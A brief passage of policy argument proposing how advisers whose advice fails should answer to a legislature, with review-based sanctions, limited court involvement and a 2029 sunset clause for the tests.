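When a result counts against the advice, the adviser should have to explain it to the legislature in public. Losing a post or a contract should depend on whether the reviewer finds carelessness, and the courts should get involved only if there is evidence of dishonesty or recklessness. The legislature also has an obligation to read the review, and it could give its members a reason to do so by writing into the law that the tests end on 31 December 2029 unless they vote to keep them.
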